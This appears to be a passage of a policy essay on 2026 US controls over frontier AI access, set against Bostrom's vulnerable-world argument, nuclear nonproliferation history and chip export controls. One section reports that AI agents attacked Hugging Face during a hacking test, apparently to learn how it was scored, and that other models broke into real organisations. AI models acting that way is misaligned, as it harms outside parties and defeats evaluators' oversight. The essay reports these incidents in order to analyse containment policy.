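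An informal hold is easy to lift, and OpenAI did release GPT-5.6. But a company that agrees to wait has no written refusal to challenge in court, and its customers may never learn why a product is late. Leicht expects delay to become the usual method. Once officials see every model first, they can hold one back by taking longer to test it, without formally forbidding its release.

In August the administration declined to publish the framework it had been preparing on access to frontier models. Leicht thought this pointed towards secret guidance on who may use the best systems. In his account, nobody planned this result. Officials react to one real danger after another, often overreach, and then retreat part of the way, so each episode leaves some extra control in place. The events of June fit this account fairly well. The foreign-national ban on Fable 5 ended, but by then Anthropic had accepted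 that officials would examine its safeguards before letting a model go on sale.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed a commitment at the White House to police themselves. The Associated Press reported that the commitment covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). The commitment has no legal force and leaves decisions about access with the companies.

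Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 that day, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents where the law permits. Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) describes it as a task force that coordinates policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

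The White House has published few details, but Hindustan Times summarises a charter that other media reported. The vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael and the director of the government's personnel office. Hegseth is also a member. The force will study biosecurity and risks to the financial system, energy, transport, agriculture and the water supply. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards.

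The force has 120 days to report to Trump, which gives it until 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement on 4 October. Its report is to cover security, civil liberties and the possible harm from excessive regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The force can currently recommend controls but cannot refuse anyone access to a model. Its leadership still matters because Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, which would be among the main beneficiaries if he recommended that the government keep the most capable models for itself.

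The Department of Justice set up a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will work with Clayton to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It is meant to pursue misuse and has no announced role in deciding who may use a model.

### After the November elections

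In the elections of 3 November 2026, the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) includes an early estimate of as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House of Representatives. Even 56 seats would be fewer than the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and both totals would be far below the two-thirds majorities, 67 and 290, needed to override a presidential veto.

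Trump therefore keeps the instruments he used in 2026. As the law firm Jones Walker points out, his administration created them without new legislation, and the election does not rescind them. But the new majorities can demand documents, summon officials and withhold money from agencies. The firm expects early hearings on procurement terms and on how models are tested before release. Committees might then obtain the classified threshold and the August framework, although they would probably have to read the threshold in closed session.

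Many of the incoming Democrats want the government to control AI more tightly. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that others would go further. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed favours an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines can be sold. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development.

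Such an agency would be a stricter gatekeeper than the one the June order created, because developers could not decline to take part. It would also have to follow a public statute, which courts could interpret and Congress could change. The government as a whole would then have more control over AI, but an individual official such as the Commerce Secretary might have less than he exercised in June.

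Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If this becomes a rule, more of the companies' chips will stay where American officials can inspect them, restrict them or claim computing time on them.

### The European Union and China

European Union officials can also demand access to a model, but under a published law, the AI Act. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model, require access to it and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A request for access must state its legal basis and purpose, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

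RUSI regards this as the crucial difference from the American order, which gives the government first access on criteria that outsiders cannot see. A European developer or journalist can look up what officials may ask for. The AI Office also has no army or intelligence service that might want to use the model. But RUSI notes that companies hesitate to give a regulator access, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes, so it does not limit how European armed forces use AI.

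China's government supervises the content of public AI services more closely than the spread of the models. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not apply to organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China. Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights, and once people abroad have the weights, Beijing cannot decide who uses them. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to RUSI, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

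However, a Chinese developer would find it much harder than an American one to refuse its government. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, and a company has little prospect of defeating a security ministry in court. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and won one of its two cases. China thus has looser gatekeeping over some advanced models than the United States had in June, but also fewer limits on what the state can demand from their developers.

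The United States tries to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips, though it has licensed the sale of some, such as Nvidia's H200. In November Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips", and acknowledged it would make its own if American companies sold it none. Bessent told an interviewer that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi without giving details. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he had just said at the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments had thus made no public agreement on who may use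 advanced AI.

### Gatekeeping or state monopoly?

Whether the American measures amount to gatekeeping or to a state monopoly depends on who could still use the models at full capability. The table shows who lost and who kept access under each measure.

| Measure | Who lost access | Who kept access | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation | The Department of War, and contractors in their work for it | All other customers | Procurement, with gatekeeping over contractors |
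| Early-access order | Nobody | The developer, joined by the government before release | Voluntary testing |
| Directive of 12 June | Foreign nationals by order, and all customers in effect | Anthropic's remaining staff | Gatekeeping |
| Reported holds | People waiting for a release or an invitation | The developer and its existing users | Informal gatekeeping |
| September accord | Nobody | Everyone who already had it | Self-regulation |

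None of these measures made the US government the sole unrestricted user of a frontier model. The British government's AISI could test two GPT-6 models with their cyber safeguards off, and OpenAI could use the same versions. The United States did not have a strategic monopoly either, since Chinese companies were developing capable models and open-weight models were only months behind closed ones.

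The supply chain designation raises the separate question of whether the government abused its control. The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The majority in Washington saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy, and attributed it to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. If the full court rehears the case, it may have to decide between these accounts. Even on the majority's account, Anthropic lost business throughout the defence industry because it would not drop two limits on the use of its product.

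The early-access order is the measure most likely to develop into a state monopoly. The government now sees a covered model before others get it. If it could extend the four weeks indefinitely while its own agencies used the model, it would be the only user outside the developer. For a complete monopoly, it would also have to restrict the developer, for example by letting the company's engineers run the full version only on government work. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar arrangement with the contractors who operated its plants. The public could still have a weaker version, and the developer could remain a private company.

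The administration's existing powers would cover only part of this. Export controls could probably end access for AISI and any other foreign tester. But neither export controls nor the June order clearly allows a president to stop an American company from using its own model at home or selling the full version to American customers. For that, he would need a new law, a bold reading of the Defense Production Act or the company's agreement.

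Agreement is the easiest of the three to imagine. A developer that feared another directive, or wanted a large defence contract, could promise to supply the most capable version of its model only to the government. This would not require an Act of Congress, and there would be no order for a court to review. But the government would need the same promise from every other leading American developer. Even then, if open-weight models stay a few months behind, it would have to keep obtaining new models to stay ahead.

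## The case for restricting access, and whether restriction works

American officials cited national security when they cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and that year's cyber tests suggest they had reason to worry. The case for restricting a dangerous technology has three premises and does not depend on how well one administration restricted access.

Premise A: Some technologies would let a few people do catastrophic harm.

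Premise B: Defences cannot keep up once many people have such a technology.

Premise C: Restricting access keeps the capability from spreading.

Conclusion: Governments should restrict access to such technologies.

Premises A and B are the reasons someone might want to restrict access. Premise C is about whether restriction works, and it is the easiest of the three to check against history.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

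The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known version of Premise A in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back after drawing it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

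To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom changes a fact of physics. The physicist Leo Szilard really did think of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In the thought experiment, Szilard realises that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but he can't persuade them without telling them why, which spreads the secret. Suppose he convinces President Roosevelt, and the government bans nuclear physics outside its own laboratories. Physicists who lost their jobs now have time to wonder what the secret is. Some work it out and tell their friends, and scientists abroad discover it independently. Confiscating the ingredients wouldn't work either, because every town is full of glass and metal.

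A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to make. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some future technology will have no such obstacle, and will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world economic output lasting over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

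The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a disease that kills billions in that time, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Groups with such aims have existed, including al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

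### A million users or ten

The thought experiment relies on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion.

Suppose that a million people have unrestricted access to a technology, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause a catastrophe in any given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

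1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With ten users and the same individual odds, it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001%

or about one in 100,000. Restricting access from a million people to ten has made a catastrophe that was more likely than not into a remote one.

The assumption that users act independently matters because real attackers copy each other, and Bostrom expects a first nuclear attack to put the idea into more people's heads. If users tend to act together while their individual odds stay the same, catastrophic years become rarer but bring more attacks. In the extreme case, where either all million users attack or none do, such a year comes once in a million years on average and brings a million attacks.

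The ten users may also differ from the million. To be as dangerous as the million together, each of the ten would need a yearly chance of about 9.5%, which is absurd for a randomly chosen person but less so for a government in a crisis. Bostrom thinks a handful of holders is not very alarming if only someone with extraordinary motives would use the weapon, but becomes alarming if there is an advantage to striking first, because then an ordinary leader has a reason to use it. During the Cold War, missile submarines were so hard to find that neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track, confining the bomb to a few states would have given much less protection.

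Mild restriction may achieve little. In the example, halving the number of users would reduce the yearly chance from 63% to 39%, but that calculation requires knowing the odds. Bostrom assumes that nobody knows, to within several factors of ten, how many people with apocalyptic motives it would take to devastate civilisation. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only about 5% or 10%. On a logarithmic scale, halving a number moves it about 0.3 of a factor of ten. If the uncertainty spans four factors of ten, halving the number brings it below the threshold for devastation in only about 7.5% of cases. The same reasoning applies to halving the number of users, so a licensing office would need to exclude nearly everyone to make a large difference.

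The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming vulnerable in this way. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that people often warn of small groups doing more and more damage with guns, germs, aeroplanes or computer hacking, but he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend. He also worries that thinking about unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy. AISI's tests now provide something like a series for hacking, since the cyber tasks that models can complete have been getting longer every few months, but they measure what models can do rather than the damage Hanson was asking about. His objection is stronger in biology, where the trial published in February 2026 found no sign that AI had made novices more competent. Still, the lack of a trend is only limited reassurance, because a single discovery could create the danger, as in Szilard's story.

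Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, object to putting probabilities on AI catastrophes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car accidents, or an exact model, as players have for poker, and AI risk has neither. The one-in-a-million chance in the example is invented, and a different guess would change the result enormously. At one in a billion, the million users would cause a catastrophe about once in a thousand years. More users still mean more risk at any fixed odds, but a government cannot tell from this whether the risk is large enough to justify a restriction.

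### Can defences keep up?

An attacker has to find only one way into a hospital's computers, while the hospital has to close all of them. The attacker can also start using a new tool the day it comes out, but the hospital first has to find the money, test the tool and train its staff, and it may need permission to shut down a system for repairs. These differences are the main reason to believe Premise B.

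Narayanan and Kapoor still think governments should reject nonproliferation for AI and invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Some of the measures they suggest are specific to AI, such as early-warning systems and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. Others, such as protecting the free press, would be useful anyway. They prefer control at the lowest practical level, by the people and organisations that use AI, and regard control by a government or a handful of developers as fragile. If a country relies on keeping a model secret and someone leaks the weights, it has no second defence. Restriction can also leave many organisations dependent on the same few models and exposed to the same weaknesses. Computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

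The best precedent for opponents of restriction is in computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual input to see what breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them, but defenders used them to greater effect because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Software companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and got better at distributing repairs, all without anyone having to license the use of computers.

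For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus defences on the steps after an attacker gets advice. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

The fuzzer precedent is weaker for the models of late 2026. A fuzzer finds flaws and a person has to do the rest, whereas GPT-6 Astra took over an entire simulated company network in an AISI test. Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay in May, before that result. But the simulation had no security team defending the network, so it did not show whether an AI attacker would beat real defenders with equally good AI.

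Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that defenders may struggle at first. When the internet was new, fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, and AI may again give attackers the advantage over schools, hospitals and power grids. They admit, too, that governments have a poor record on resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. An advocate of restriction can fairly reply that resilience works better in theory than in most hospitals' computer systems. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that a government too disorganised to pay for hospital security will also struggle to run a strict licensing system for years.

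Some of the disagreement comes from different expectations about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and competition because they expect people to remain in control of AI. They acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, harder to contain. They recommend them cautiously and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

Premise B seems more plausible for disease than for hacking. A software company can send out a repair within days, though many customers will be slow to install it. A vaccine against a new disease takes months at best, too late for people who die in the meantime. In cybersecurity, the case for restriction is mainly a case for delay, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of it. They think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, if governments do it well, and that limiting access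 to advanced systems might help in the short run. They reject a policy that relies on restriction permanently.

### Centrifuges in twenty countries

Governments have restricted uranium enrichment long enough to test Premise C. The usual method today is the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards. In *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, Burr traces American policy to 1954, when the United States opposed Brazil's attempt to buy centrifuges from West Germany. In 1960 the United States and its allies agreed to keep the technology secret.

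In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined what this policy had achieved. Nine years earlier, he had warned that accelerators might offer a poorly supervised route to a bomb. For the 2014 paper, he studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret assessments by the American and British governments. According to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp, his team covered 21 programmes, examined the centrifuge's technical requirements and spoke to programme directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

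He concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Technology had once been a real barrier, but that barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary machine tools and engineering skills improved while the basic centrifuge design stayed the same. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that 13 out of 20 succeeded without outside help. The two counts probably use slightly different criteria, but both come to about two-thirds. A small centrifuge plant is also hard to detect, so a ban on building one is difficult to enforce.

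Like any history of this kind, the study is limited to countries that had centrifuge programmes. If export controls persuaded some other government that a programme would be too difficult, that government would not appear among the twenty. The study can therefore show that controls failed to stop many determined countries, but not how many less determined ones they discouraged.

Kemp did not want to abolish controls because, according to Nextgov, he thought they still slowed the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, adds that a country cut off from suppliers has to develop everything itself and spend time finding out why things don't work. Controls may matter most where a government is already bad at running research. Kemp thought this was true of Libya and possibly of Iraq, whose political and bureaucratic institutions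 held them back.

Far fewer countries have built bombs than could have. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but not bombs, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Kemp told MIT News that most weapon-capable states seem satisfied with having the option. They value their trade and alliances with countries that oppose proliferation, and many regard giving up nuclear weapons as part of being a respectable state. He therefore wanted governments to do more to reduce countries' motives for building a bomb, by easing the security threats that make them want one and by making its pursuit shameful instead of prestigious. He admitted that changing the bomb's prestige would require the United States to scrutinize its own arsenal.

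Jenkins credits much of this restraint to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. By his count, only nine members had ever done secret nuclear work or been suspected of it, and all but Iraq and Syria gave it up, willingly or under pressure, well before they had a weapon. His count seems to leave out North Korea, which joined the treaty, broke it, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, the treaty has had few open failures, though nearly every state is a member.

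For centrifuges, Premise C is mostly false in the long run. Restriction did not stop the capability from spreading, but the spread did less harm than one might expect because few of the new holders wanted a bomb. That is reassuring only while the holders are governments. A government can offer Sweden a security guarantee or threaten Libya with sanctions, but it has nothing to offer a person who wants to destroy the world. Such people would be among the holders of the technologies in Premise A, and a policy aimed at motives would not work on them. Bostrom doubts that changing people's preferences could do much against a weapon as easy to make as his imaginary one, since a few remaining attackers would be enough.

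### The Iraqi engineer at CERN

An Iraqi engineer visited CERN in the spring of 1979 and wanted to know in detail how it had built the large magnet at the centre of an experiment called NA10. Jafar Dhia Jafar, later the head of Iraq's bomb programme, had sent him to a physicist Jafar had worked with at CERN earlier in the decade. Jafar had trained in Britain and published a dozen papers on experiments at Birmingham and CERN.

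He said that Iraq might use such a magnet to store energy. Erkman and colleagues point out that storing energy would have required a superconducting magnet, and this one was conventional. The physicist in charge of the magnet mentioned the odd explanation to Gsponer, who worked on the same experiment. Gsponer knew that the wartime Oak Ridge plant had arranged its calutrons in large ovals to save steel and avoid wasting the magnetic field. The NA10 magnet's design took the same idea further. It looked like a sliced orange with alternate segments removed, with room for six calutron tanks in the gaps.

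Gsponer left CERN in 1980 and became the first director of a peace research institute in Geneva. In a document for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he warned that improvements in electromagnetic separation had made it a serious proliferation risk, and he named Iraq. He failed to interest disarmament specialists, and experts told him that disclosing such information could endanger him and his former colleagues. He stopped speaking about Iraq in public, years before the 1991 pictures confirmed his suspicion.

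CERN exists to share fundamental research with scientists of every nationality. The physicist who received the engineer pointed out that the answers he gave were already in the scientific literature. He also told the Journal de Genève in 1995 that, as far as he knew, the engineer had seen neither the original engineering plans nor the special processes CERN had developed for making the magnet. Iraq eventually chose a different design for its calutrons. These facts support CERN's account. A rule that kept the engineer out of the building would have made Iraq's work less convenient and denied it an expert's time, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the programme.

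Gsponer complains mainly that no one took the warning seriously at the time, which he thinks might have changed events. He may be right, but he had inferred a secret programme from one conversation about a magnet, and a government would have needed more than that to act. He also suspects that Western intelligence agencies knew about the calutrons long before 1991 and only pretended to be surprised, but his evidence for this is much weaker than his evidence about the visit.

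The case also shows how a country can move from one route to another. Iraq was buying a reactor from France when Israeli agents blew up its reactor cores in a French warehouse in April 1979. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor. Erkman and colleagues argue that the bombing made uranium enrichment the priority, although Iraq must have studied calutrons earlier, since the visit to CERN came two years before the bombing. Calutrons needed much less foreign expertise than centrifuges. They were also obsolete, and the United States had long ago allowed information about them to be published, which may explain why so few people were looking for them.

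Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began. Restriction or Iraq's own weak institutions could explain its slow progress, and Kemp's remark about Iraq suggests that a combination of the two was responsible.

### Chips as the new uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose applying nuclear nonproliferation to AI. They suggest three ways to keep powerful AI from terrorists and small pariah states, but not from the great powers, which they expect to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects.

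Under "compute security", governments would record where advanced AI chips are, check shipments and inventories, and stop smugglers. Chip-makers could add a feature that reports a chip's location. "Information security" means protecting model weights from theft, including by a developer's own staff. "AI security" covers the safeguards on models in public use. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these safeguards to the checks that DNA synthesis companies make before filling an order, and want governments to give AI companies incentives to detect and refuse malicious users.

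They distinguish the engineering in these proposals from the political work, which is harder. Adding a location feature to a chip is a well-defined task, but enforcing export controls and confirming that old chips are out of use require continual effort against people who adapt.

The proposal assumes that chips can be a control point for AI, as uranium was for nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree, arguing that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium and there is no easy way around that requirement. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are common knowledge and rivals can match the leading models within months.

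Each side is right about a different group. Training the best model in the world takes a vast number of chips, and a government can make those difficult to get. People who will settle for last year's capability need far fewer, and an attacker who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to train anything. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for the same result to a third every year. The university with 300 chips, which would at first need 26 years to train a model at California's threshold, could after three years train an equally capable one in about a year.

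The gap between closed and open-weight models puts a rough limit on what restriction can achieve. Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available models trail the frontier by "a few months, not years", but they give no measurement. AISI's comparison supports them: two open-weight models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could complete tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the leading models could. This calculation crudely combines two measurements, and a comparison of two models can miss weaknesses that would show up in a real attack. But it suggests that an attacker who cannot get the best closed model still has a capable alternative.

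A delay of a few months may be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities, as those in Anthropic's Project Glasswing do. Otherwise restriction only postpones the attack. The delay could also grow if the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models decided to keep their weights private, but American export rules could neither force nor prevent that decision.

### Export controls on chips

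The evidence on chip export controls is hard to interpret, partly because the United States keeps changing them and partly because smugglers evade them. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that governments cannot track chips well. If a single developer had obtained all 140,000, they would be more than enough for one very large training run, but smugglers probably spread them among many buyers.

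The controls did cause difficulties for Chinese developers. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese models have nevertheless stayed within months of the American ones. Critics can take this as proof that the controls failed, while supporters can reply that the Chinese models would otherwise have been level or ahead. There is no way to test what would have happened without the controls.

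These results also concern a large state with its own chip industry. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from terrorists and pariah states, which should be easier because these buyers have less money and no chip factories. But it would also achieve less, since a terrorist group would be more likely to download or steal a model than to train one. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that chip controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available, though they regard the controls as a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree.

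To go further, a government would have to restrict open-weight models too, and perhaps online access to capable models. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to get around each measure and officials to respond with a stricter one. They ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every new model or limit AI researchers' movement between countries. Where restriction stops also affects how much power the government gains.

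The American attempt to control encryption supports their prediction that technology spreads despite such measures, at least when it is software. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, and for decades the government nearly monopolised the advanced forms, which needed expensive machines. Then academics published new methods and ordinary computers became fast enough to run them. The government restricted exports, proposed built-in access for its own agencies and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of one method on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations rolled back most of the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

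Encryption mostly protects people, so its spread was fortunate. A technology that mostly helped attackers would have spread just as easily once computers became cheap, and the government's failure to stop it would have been a disaster. The episode is therefore evidence against Premise C but does not affect Premises A and B. Bostrom accepts that neither secrecy nor control of materials would be enough if a weapon were sufficiently easy to make. He instead imagines constant surveillance of everyone, in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones while software looks for signs that the wearer is preparing an attack. He says almost nothing in the paper about how governments might abuse such a system, though he stresses that he does not regard the objections as weak. Anyone who wants to use his argument to support a policy also has to weigh the risk of that abuse.

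### When the restricted holders are the danger

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Both companies would be trusted with the most capable systems under a restrictive policy, and no outsider had stolen their models or persuaded them to attack.

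The calculation comparing a million users with ten omits this danger because it counts only people who choose to do harm. A company that counts as one user may run thousands of agents at once, and the harm they do depends on how well the company contains them, not on how carefully a ministry chose the company. Restricting access to ten such companies would reduce the number of malicious people with access but leave this risk unchanged.

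The incidents do not support free access either. OpenAI and Anthropic have large safety teams and still failed to contain their models. Thousands of smaller organisations running equally capable agents would presumably have more such accidents and notice fewer of them. If governments restrict advanced AI to a few holders, they also need to inspect how those holders, including their own agencies, test and run it. The agencies would be running the same models, perhaps in secret and without an outside body like METR to investigate when something went wrong.

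## The case that state control concentrates power

A government that restricts a dangerous technology has to exempt somebody, at least the officials who test it. The argument that restriction concentrates power depends on premise 3, that restriction tends to leave the government as the only unrestricted user, and premise 4, that being the only unrestricted user gives the government power that existing checks do not contain. Critics of nuclear weapons and nuclear power made versions of both claims decades before anyone applied them to AI.

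### The bomb and its chain of command

In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies need a particular kind of political organisation to work. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, and he wrote that "the internal social system of the bomb must be authoritarian". No country can let a missile crew vote on whether to fire, or leave the decision open to influences that might make it unpredictable, so the people who handle the weapon need a central, rigid chain of command, whoever governs the country.

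The US Air Force followed this logic in 1973, when Harold Hering, a major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Stopping to question an order delays one patrol in the infantry, but among missile officers it could make the deterrent useless in an attack that lasts half an hour.

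Winner limited his claim to the organisation around the weapon. He thought democracies would have to keep its habits from spreading into the rest of government. To explain how they might spread, he drew on Russell Ayres, who in 1975 examined what recycling plutonium as ordinary reactor fuel would do to civil liberties. Ayres expected the pressure to free the executive from courts and legislatures to grow with the amount of plutonium. If someone stole enough for a bomb, he thought, the case for searching the whole country would be overwhelming. If the police knew that 8 stolen kilograms were somewhere in a city of 400,000 homes, a judge who demanded evidence against each household before allowing a search would in practice leave the thief with the plutonium, and few judges would demand it.

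Many social scientists rejected Winner's whole approach. Winner (2020) recalls in *The whale and the reactor* that they thought class struggle, party battles, elections and the quality of leaders were more urgent subjects than the politics of objects. Nuclear weapons give them some support. The nine states that have them include France and India as well as North Korea, so the same device is compatible with very different regimes. Winner never claimed otherwise, but granting this leaves his claim covering little more than a military command, and armies had rigid chains of command long before 1945.

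His reasoning applies better to storing an AI model than to using it. Because the weights are easy to copy, a developer has good reason to vet its staff and limit access to the file. But millions of people can use the same model over the internet without any chain of command. A government that imposes one on them does so by choice, because it fears what some users will do.

### Jungk's "nuclear state"

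In *The Nuclear State*, the Austrian writer Robert Jungk (1977) extended the worry from bombs to power stations. He saw no fundamental difference between peaceful and military uses of nuclear energy. He accepted that safety measures could remove some of the danger, but expected accidents to continue and feared that one would eventually be a disaster. He also predicted that once there were enough reactors and waste sites, the need for "strict surveillance and control" would permanently shape the political climate, as quoted in a summary by the Robert Jungk Bibliothek, a library in Salzburg.

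The prediction is based on a series of sensible precautions, each leading to the next. A plant that holds dangerous material needs guards, and the guards need to know which employees might help a thief. The security service then starts looking into the employees' friends and the protesters outside. Nobody can say when this should stop, because some of the waste remains dangerous for tens of thousands of years.

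West Germany had already provided an example. Around the new year of 1976, its domestic intelligence service secretly bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a senior manager in the nuclear industry, whom it wrongly suspected of helping terrorists. Fear of nuclear terrorism had led officials to spy on an innocent man, as Jungk's account would predict. But the magazine Der Spiegel was still able to expose the operation in 1977, and the affair contributed to the interior minister's resignation the following year.

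Germany's later history is the best objection to Jungk, who was too pessimistic about ordinary nuclear power. Protesters campaigned against it for decades, a party that opposed it entered government, and parliament passed laws to end it. The last three German reactors closed in April 2023. France kept its reactors, which supply most of its electricity, and continued to hold competitive elections. In Jungk's defence, he feared an economy that ran on plutonium, and West Germany abandoned its main reprocessing plant and its fast-breeder reactor around 1990, so the most dangerous version of that economy never arrived.

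His reasoning also poses a problem for critics of state control, because he expected surveillance to grow with the number of dangerous sites. A government can inspect five guarded data centres that run a dangerous AI model, but if the model runs on five million home computers, a government that wants to prevent misuse has a reason to watch five million homes. Wide distribution therefore weakens the state's monopoly on the technology but may strengthen its case for watching everybody.

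### Wills and Scarry on the presidency

The historian Garry Wills, in *Bomb Power* (2010), blames the atomic bomb for a lasting increase in the power of the American presidency. The Manhattan Project spent enormous sums without the knowledge of most members of Congress, and Wills argues that its success made it a model for later presidents' covert operations and secret agencies. A president might also have to respond to a nuclear attack within minutes, too quickly to consult Congress. In Wills's account, the country therefore lived in a permanent emergency and came to regard the president as commander of the whole nation instead of only its armed forces.

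The 1953 Supreme Court case *United States v. Reynolds* fits his description of secrecy. Three civilian engineers had died in a military plane crash, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the plane had carried secret equipment, and the Court accepted this without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment.

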